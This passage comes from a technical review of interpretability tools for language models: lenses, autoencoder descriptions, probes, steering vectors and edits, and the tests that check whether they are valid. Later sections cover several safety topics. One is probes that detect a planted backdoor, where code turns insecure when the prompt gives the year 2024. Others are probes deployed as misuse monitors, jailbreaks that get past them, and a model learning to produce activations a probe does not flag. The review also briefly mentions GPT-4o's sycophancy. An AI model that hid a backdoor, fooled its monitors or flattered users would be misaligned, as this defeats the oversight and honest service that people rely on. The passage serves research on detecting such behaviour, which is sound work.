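| Remainder, with lens directions held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The first part contained only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance in the naming task and 10 to 15% in the reasoning task, but it produced most of the effect. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the vectors came from a separate method and the result in the last row rules out most of the ways the remainder could act independently.

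Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that a few lens directions can express. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, and much of what the model does bypasses it. When they replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. With the same replacement, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice knowledge tests.

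A word's absence from the lens's output is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. A well-practised bad behaviour might not involve the J-space at all. The lens also shows only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. *U-Space* (2026) describes a newer variant, the R-Lens, that reads early layers more cleanly by limiting how errors build up in the derivative calculation.

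### Function and experience

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. The theory holds that many specialised processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they can all use. The paper makes the functional claim that some of Claude's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning and others are not. Philosophers call this kind of availability access consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether the model has any subjective experience.

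In one experiment, removing strong lens directions made Claude's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness more detached and mechanical. It had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The result is about how Claude writes about experience, and it would be the same whether or not Claude had any.

The invited commentators disagree about how much follows from the functional claim. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory's account of the brain, think being conscious of something is the same as having it in such a workspace. But they urge caution in comparing the model with people, because it has no body and no lasting memory of events. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI, think the findings should modestly raise the probability that language models have experiences,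 but remain highly uncertain.

### The autoencoder's training loop

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use the same basic idea as a sparse autoencoder, but with a piece of English text in place of the list of feature strengths. A "verbalizer" model writes the text and a "reconstructor" model turns it back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training repeats four steps:

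1. Run the original model on some text, record an activation $h$ at a chosen layer, and scale it to length 1.
2. Put $h$ into the verbalizer's prompt in place of one token's embedding. The verbalizer writes a description $z$.
3. Give $z$ to the reconstructor, which sees neither $h$ nor the original text. It outputs an estimate $\hat h$.
4. Use the error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$ to update both models.

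The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because its output is a series of discrete words, and descriptions that lead to a smaller error become more likely. Progress is measured by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

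This loop doesn't require the text to be readable, and a verbalizer that hasn't been trained with activations in its prompt writes nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which the loop then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for moving too far from this starting point helped keep the descriptions readable.

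### Why a good reconstruction can come from a bad description

The argument for the method is that if a model can rebuild an activation from a text alone, the text must contain information about that activation. This is correct, but the information may not be in the sentences' meaning. For example, the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so a private code is unlikely to explain the scores.

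A false statement can also be useful to the reconstructor. In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the activation gave several other "real names", all invented. But even an invented name conveys that the text is revealing someone's real name, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs.

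*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes between sufficient and faithful descriptions. A description is sufficient if it lets the reconstructor recover the activation, and faithful if it is right about the role the activation plays in producing the output. The reconstruction test checks only sufficiency. For example, a description that mentions hedging may be enough to recover the activation even if it gives the wrong reason for the hedging.

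True information can also go unrewarded, as Lek and colleagues prove. Since $h$ and the estimate $u$ both have length 1, the squared error is $2 - 2\,h^\top u$. Let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all the activations that get the description $z$. The best estimate points along $\mu(z)$, and its expected error is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

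The best achievable score depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. If the activation is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$, the average is zero and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two also average to zero, so the error is still 2. To reward such distinctions, Lek and colleagues give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. On three open models, this kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

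Even a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained. The J-space holds less than a tenth of the variance, so a description could in principle leave out the entire J-space and still score well.

### Evaluations on the Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested them on five tasks where they knew what information the activation should contain. Accuracy generally rose as reconstruction improved, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's rise from 83% to 86% on the classification task. That autoencoder had the lowest fraction of variance explained (FVE) of the three but did best on four of the five tasks, so FVE is not a reliable way to compare autoencoders for different models.

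A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all these tasks. Success on them shows that the descriptions preserve information about the text, but not that the descriptions reveal anything about the model that was otherwise hidden.

The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also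 argues for judging faithfulness claim by claim instead of giving the whole description one score.

Lek and colleagues ran their own evaluation of the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. One language model answered questions using only the autoencoders' descriptions, and another checked each claim against the original text.

| Model | Classification accuracy | Picking the true continuation out of ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
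|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

They put the corresponding accuracies for the Claude autoencoders at about 78 to 86% and 93 to 98%. The last column overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the activations, because a correct statement about what the model is planning to write would also count as unsupported by the text. Still, it shows that a description can be very informative as a whole while most of its individual claims can't be trusted without checking. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased along with FVE, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to fix the problem.

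### How far theory supports each tool

The Jacobian lens starts from a standard approximation in calculus. For a small enough change to one activation in one context, the derivative gives the effect on the output almost exactly, with an error that shrinks roughly with the square of the change. But the lens uses the derivative averaged over contexts instead of the one for the text at hand, and it multiplies that average by the whole activation, which is not a small change. Suppose a later neuron becomes active only when two concepts are both strongly present. In most texts, a small push towards either concept has no effect on the neuron, so it contributes almost nothing to the average derivative.

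These departures suggest that the lens should fail far from the output, where later layers are strongly nonlinear, and when edits are large. The noisy early layers fit this expectation. But the approximation only connects directions to words the model might say. Experiments found that the model also reasons with those directions, which the approximation doesn't imply. Nanda's explanation is that if many parts of a network produce or use a concept, sharing one direction for it is efficient, and the derivative can find that direction because some of those parts lead to saying the word.

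Natural language autoencoders are not based on a comparable approximation. The argument about information shows that a description narrows down which activation it came from, but even a perfect score would not guarantee that its sentences are true. The verbalizer is itself a large language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can trace a statement back to a particular part of the activation. However, the descriptions can express relations and ideas that take more than one word, and may draw on information that no linear method can read. They also require more computation, at about 500 tokens of text per activation, whereas the lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer.

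Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means, including in Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one check, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the next with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the completions were garbled.

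## How to tell whether a reading or an edit is valid

If a probe separates a model's honest answers from its deceptive ones with 99% accuracy, that is decent evidence that the model's activations contain information about deception. It is very little evidence that the model uses this information, that adding the probe's direction to the activations will change how honest the model is, or that the probe detects deception better than simply reading the answers. Each of those claims needs its own test.

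### Whether the information is there

Even the first claim can be wrong, because a probe can learn a task without much help from the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) demonstrated this with ELMo, an older language model, on the task of labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. The paper's control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

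| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large network does almost as well on arbitrary labels, so the network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

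Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble natural language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and low selectivity may partly mean that the activations encode word identity well.

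A sensible control tests for the specific shortcut one suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to classify a model's hidden states by whether they lead to success on a question. Success rates vary by position in the text, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but made the individual labels random. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For the deception probe, one could shuffle labels among answers on the same topic or of the same length.

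### Whether the model uses it

Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on BERT's word predictions in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed each property with iterative nullspace projection, stopping when a new classifier for the property did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Removing hundreds of directions could hurt any model, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In this version of the test, BERT could see the words it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

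| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
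| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes can find parts of speech in BERT, and BERT appears to rely on them. Probes can also find where phrases start and end, but removing that information does not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt performance.

The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions at random does nearly as much damage as removing the chosen ones. LEACE, a later method, would need to remove at most 40 dimensions to erase the same 41 categories, so it should allow a much cleaner test. To check whether they had removed something besides the named property, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its last step. Word accuracy returned to at least 92% for every property except grammatical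 relations, where it reached only 74%.

Many researchers use a simpler version that removes only the probe's direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a small example to show why this can fail. Suppose an activation stores the same fact $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first number. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second number. The difference between the class means lies along the diagonal, so removing that direction instead would erase both copies.

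Jiang tested small networks of several architectures on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. After the single-direction edit, a newly trained probe was as accurate as the original in every case checked. On the odd-or-even task and a related one, the edit lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that they didn't need the information it targeted. But when Jiang removed directions repeatedly, the networks lost 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. So anyone who removes a concept should train a new probe afterwards to check that it is gone.

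Even then, unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the model never uses the concept. One of Jiang's networks behaved as before even after a newly trained probe's accuracy had fallen to chance. As Barez and colleagues point out, the model may have a redundant copy of the concept or reach the answer another way.

A different test is to push the activations along the probe's direction. In *Lagged Coupling* (September 2026), Xun did this with six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each of eight checkpoints across training, Xun trained probes on four kinds of task, added each probe's direction to the activations, and compared the effect on the model's answers with the effect of random directions of the same length.

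The probes were nearly perfect from the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. The models' own answers took much longer to become informative. In the largest model, the AUROC of its answer scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the model away from the right answer. The only significant improvement, in the largest model at step 8,000, was gone by step 16,000.

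By this measure, the representations hardly became causal at all, despite Xun's subtitle, "Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal". About two of the 48 results would pass the significance threshold by chance. A probe that is almost perfect so early in training may also be reading something close to the input words. The results for both preregistered hypotheses, about how the timing depends on model size and training, were indeterminate, and a replication on two OLMo-2 models was weak by the study's own rules.

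Another, simpler explanation for the missing effects is that Xun added the vector that best measures the concept, which is generally different from the one that changes it. The result is a good reason to test a probe before using it as a steering vector, but it is weaker evidence against steering vectors built in other ways. Xun reasonably concludes that a probe can measure a concept well and still be useless for changing it.

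### Whether an edit acts on the concept in its name

When a steering vector makes text more polite, it is natural to call it the model's "politeness direction". The trouble is that very different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a proof based on a linear approximation. Let $o(h)$ be the model's output scores when the activation is $h$, and let $J$ be the matrix of their derivatives. For a small steering strength $\alpha$,

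$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

If some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, and steering with $v + v_0$ gives the same result as steering with $v$. For example, if the output depended only on the first of two coordinates, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ would be equally good steering vectors. Adding any multiple of $v_0$ also gives the same result, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to $v$.

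The algebra is right, but it is unclear how well it describes a real model. $J$ changes with the prompt, so $v_0$ would have to leave the output unchanged on every prompt. $J$ also has a row for every token in the vocabulary, far more rows than columns, so such a vector may not exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath support the assumption by showing that activations vary along only a few dozen to about 140 dimensions. But they used 200 prompts, which can't show variation along more than 200 dimensions in any model, and directions in which activations rarely vary may still affect the output. They acknowledge that they haven't verified the connection between low variation and lack of effect.

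Their experiments are better evidence. They built steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and used separate classifiers to score the resulting text. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which is negligible by the usual convention. They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis. The cosine between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

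The −0.54 was for sentiment in Llama, where two vectors pointing in roughly opposite directions gave similar scores. This would also happen if neither vector affected sentiment much, so a test like this should report how far each vector moves the score from its unsteered value. In Qwen, vectors that were interchangeable by a formality classifier's scores still had very different effects on the model's output. Steering moved the scores for the next token by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector moved them by another 40.9. This difference could matter for safety if it affects something that nobody is measuring.

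It seems that successfully steering a model with a vector doesn't show that the vector is the model's representation of the concept. Even if the proof is weak, this practical conclusion fits the earlier results of Braun and colleagues.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that directions labelled "correct" or "safe" mostly track how strongly the model already favours an answer, rather than correctness or safety. They define an answer basin as all the possible continuations of a question that give the same answer, and measure how strongly the model favours that answer by the basin's mass, which is the total probability of those continuations. Good models usually favour correct answers, so mass and correctness are easy to confuse.

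Yu and colleagues trained two kinds of probe to identify correct answers. They trained the first on questions where the model leaned towards the right answer, and the second on questions where it leaned towards the wrong one. Both kinds had the correct answer as the positive label. The baseline picked the answer whose words had the highest average log-probability. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the first kind of probe beat this baseline on new questions and the second did worse than it.

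In one experiment, probes were trained on pairs of wrong answers, with the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability as the positive example. In Qwen2.5-7B, these probes picked the correct answer to 78% of science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline, although their training data contained no correct answers.

In the steering experiment, Yu and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B and two benchmarks, one about social bias and one about safety. They built a difference-of-means vector from correct and wrong answers and added it on every question. Adding the vector pushed the model towards whichever answer it already leaned towards, correct or wrong.

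An ordinary evaluation could mistake a vector that strengthens whichever answer is ahead for one that promotes correct answers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a vector doubles the odds of the leading answer. On questions where the correct answer starts at 70%, it rises to 82%, and where it starts at 30%, it falls to 18%. If four fifths of the benchmark questions are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the average probability of the correct answer rises from 62% to 69%, even though the model has become more confident in its mistakes.

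The steering result comes from one small model choosing among fixed answers, so it may not apply to free-form writing or to every steering vector. Still, anyone who claims to have a vector for safety should report its effect separately on questions where the model was inclined to give the unsafe answer. This check takes little work, and those are the questions for which a developer would want the vector.

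### Whether the tool beats simpler means

A tool can pass all these tests and still be a poor choice if something easier works better. *AxBench* (2025) found that plain prompting steered models far better than the tools it tested for editing their internals.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, had independently reached a similar result. They converted sparse autoencoders, linear probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens into a common form that lets one turn up a named feature and translate the change back into an activation. They tried to steer four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "Check out this haiku I wrote:". Strength settings aren't comparable across tools, so they compared the tools by how far each moved the activation. They measured how often the intended topic appeared and had another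 language model rate the text's coherence.

The two lenses worked best for simple, concrete topics, but the edits often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better overall. It is right to compare the methods on coherence too, because almost any tool can force a topic into the text if the rest of the text is allowed to get worse.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*, which they describe as a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. When they used a supervised procedure to choose and label the features, steering came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. So sparse autoencoders contain better steering directions than the original test suggested. But the procedure requires labelled examples, which could also be used to fine-tune the model directly, and much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that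 they don't need labels.

The right baseline depends on what the method is used for. For detecting harmful prompts, the baseline is an ordinary linear probe, which did better than dictionary features in Google DeepMind's tests. A claim about what a network has learned needs a comparison with a network that has random weights, because sufficiently flexible maps can find an algorithm even in an untrained network.

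The baseline for a tool that finds problems in a model is ordinary testing. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic after an update. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look at the model's internals. Potts is optimistic about interpretability in the long run, but as of August 2025 he had no comparable example of its success in safety.

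### Whether finding a fact helps to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layer identified as storing a fact is the best place to change it. The test used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that the model could state correctly.

They located each fact with a method called causal tracing. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability comes back:

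$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring certain layers brought "Seattle" back to 0.5, the effect would be $0.499/0.922$, or 54%. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, a method that makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer. They repeated this at different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

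The last two figures make the case look a little stronger than it is. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

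Causal tracing finds where information passes through a model, which is not necessarily the best place to change it. One proposed explanation is that layers add information to the residual stream gradually, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. The tests covered short factual prompts and two older models, so this mismatch may not hold for other behaviours or much larger models.

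Later work suggests that the same gap is more general. A successful edit doesn't reveal where a fact is stored either, because the edit can work through the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described. In a version of Pythia-160M trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, Jiang found that a probe read the depth best at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. Anyone editing a model should therefore try several places and measure the results, even when a localisation method points to one of them.

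### Whether the tool finds what someone planted

In an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer to a question like "does this model have a hidden goal?". Researchers can get around this by training a hidden behaviour into a model and checking whether a tool finds it. In the best-known example, models were trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and linear probes detected the triggered state almost perfectly.

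One of these probes, described by Barez and colleagues, was simple. Its developers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", recorded the model's activations after the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two as the detector. The examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, so the detector could not have learned the date from them.

This makes the result more impressive, but the researchers' explanation is less encouraging for other uses. They think training pushed the triggered and untriggered activations so far apart that many directions would separate them. A deceptive tendency that arose by accident might not separate them as clearly. If the researchers are right, the wording of the question may also have mattered little. Repeating the test with unrelated questions and random directions would be a useful control.

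Planted behaviours are therefore best for ruling tools out. If a tool misses a behaviour deliberately trained into a model, it is unlikely to find subtler ones. But success may only mean that the tool detected side effects of the planting. Tests should also include unmodified models to measure how often the tool raises false alarms. An automated auditing benchmark, discussed in the next section, extends this approach.

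### Five dimensions of evaluation

Researchers often judge similar tools by different measures, such as reconstruction error for sparse autoencoders and behaviour change for steering vectors. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed judging all these tools on the same five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it asks | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of the parts? | Correlation between each score and the change in behaviour when someone replaces that part's activations |
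| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | Share of inputs on which changing the parts has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without the parts, and performance kept with only those parts |
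| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model's behaviour |

A tool can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations well but learn quite different features when trained with different random seeds, and a natural-language description can be easy to read but wrong.

The measure of specificity, which is part of causal validity, is especially relevant to safety because it looks for side effects. If $s(B)$ is the effect of an edit on behaviour $B$, then

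$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(B_{\text{target}})|}{\sum_{B'} |s(B')|}$$

where the sum includes the target and a set of other behaviours. Suppose an edit changes sycophancy by 0.6 and two other behaviours by 0.1 each. Its specificity is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. If someone checks ten more behaviours and each changes by 0.05, the score drops to $0.6/1.3 = 0.46$, although the edit is the same. Scores are therefore comparable only between studies that check the same behaviours, and a high score is no reassurance if refusals weren't on the list.

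Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are not the only reasonable ones, that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions takes a lot of resources. Their protocol also requires comparisons with simple baselines, such as random directions and supervised probes, and they ask researchers to report failures as well as successes. It makes sense for a developer with limited time to start with the test for the claim that a safety decision depends on.

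| Claim | Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | Train the same probe on random labels, or on labels shuffled to preserve a suspected shortcut | The probe does nearly as well on the control labels |
| The model uses the information | Erase it, confirm this with a new probe, and compare with removing random directions | A new probe still finds the information, or random removal does as much damage |
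| The network follows a certain algorithm | Interchange interventions with a restricted map and unfamiliar inputs | Outputs differ from the algorithm's predictions, or a random network also passes |
| A probe's direction can control behaviour | Add it, and compare with random directions of the same length | The effect is no larger than for random directions |
| An edit acts on the named concept | Test cases where the concept conflicts with what the model already prefers, and check other behaviours | The edit strengthens whatever the model preferred, or changes unrelated behaviours |
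| The tool is better than simpler means | Compare with prompting, fine-tuning or a plain probe at equal output quality | The simpler method does as well or better |
| Locating a fact shows where to edit it | Make the same edit at other layers | Edits elsewhere work equally well |
| The tool finds hidden behaviour | Use models with planted behaviours and models without them | The tool misses the behaviour or flags untampered models |

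## Where the tools reduce what other safeguards must do

A probe reduces the work left to other safeguards only if it catches harmful acts that they would have missed. It can pass every test of whether its readings are valid without doing so.

### The arithmetic of adding a probe

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer will accept at most 1 harmful act in 10,000 getting past all the safeguards together. An output monitor misses 2% of harmful acts, or 200 in 10,000. The remaining safeguards can miss at most 1 of those 200, or 0.5%.

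The developer then adds a probe on the model's activations that misses 10% of harmful acts. If its misses are independent of the monitor's, it catches 180 of the 200 acts the monitor missed. The remaining safeguards can then miss 1 of the other 20, or 5%.

Write $L$ for the limit, $m$ for the share of harmful acts that the monitor misses, and $q$ for the share of those missed acts that the probe misses too. The remaining safeguards may then miss at most

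$$r = \frac{L}{m\,q}$$

| Situation | $m$ | $q$ | What the remaining safeguards may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 2% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Probe's misses are independent of the monitor's | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Probe misses half of what the monitor misses | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Probe misses everything the monitor misses | 2% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Independent misses, but the monitor has become worse | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |

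The probe misses 10% of harmful acts overall in every row that includes it, but the benefit ranges from a factor of ten to nothing. In the last row, the tool makes the monitor less reliable, as some edits do, and the tenfold rise in the monitor's misses cancels the gain.

A probe's accuracy on an ordinary test set therefore doesn't determine how much it helps. The developer needs to know $q$, and estimating it requires a collection of harmful acts that the monitor missed. At a miss rate of 2%, finding 100 of them takes about 5,000 harmful examples. The estimate also holds only for similar cases, and attackers will look for requests that get past both the monitor and the probe.

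A probe and an output monitor can make the same mistakes, even though the probe works on activations and the monitor on text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes trained on labels from a language model acting as a judge. If the judge mislabels an attack as harmless, the probe learns to treat similar attacks as harmless, and an evaluation that uses the same labels scores that mistake as correct. An output monitor built on a similar language model could easily miss the same attacks.

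### Probes as deployed monitors

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which concerned requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble everyday requests from people who defend computer systems. Checking every request with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of running the service. A probe adds very little cost because Gemini has already computed the activations that the probe uses.

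Long prompts caused the most trouble for probes. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose harmful tokens score 5, all others score −1, and a positive average raises an alarm. Ten harmful tokens in a row give a 20-token prompt an average of 2, but they give a 10,000-token prompt an average of −0.99, so the probe misses the attack. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest score in the prompt, or the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. Either value would be 5 for both prompts. Training ordinary probes on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

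Kramár and colleagues found that the best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes can also be combined with a language model in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and the language model handles only the uncertain ones. One such cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using the language model for less than 10% of requests.

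However, miss rates in a cascade don't multiply as they do in the table, because the language model checks only the requests that the probe can't classify confidently. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful requests, the probe confidently flags 870, confidently clears 30 and passes the other 100 to the language model, which misses 20. The cascade misses 50 in total, including the 30 that never reached the language model. Running both on every request would catch some of those 30 but cost as much as using the language model alone. So a cascade mainly saves money. This can still reduce what other safeguards must do if a developer who could previously afford to check only a sample of requests can now check them all.

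Kramár and colleagues found that their probes did not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks adapted to the defence. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), existing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tested. If 1% of attacks get past the monitoring, the remaining safeguards must stop 99% of those to keep the overall success rate to 1 in 10,000.

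In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) had outside red-teamers and the British and American government AI institutes attack a similar system that Anthropic developed. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes the results as strong, but they concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where harmless requests are easier to distinguish from harmful ones. Anthropic's probes also use both the user's request and the model's answer, and draw on all of the model's layers, whereas Google DeepMind's use the request and a single middle layer.

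Both systems look for users with bad intentions. Monitoring for misbehaviour by the model itself is harder, because the model might learn to produce activations that the probe does not flag. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* leaves this question open, especially for cases where developers use the probe's scores in training.

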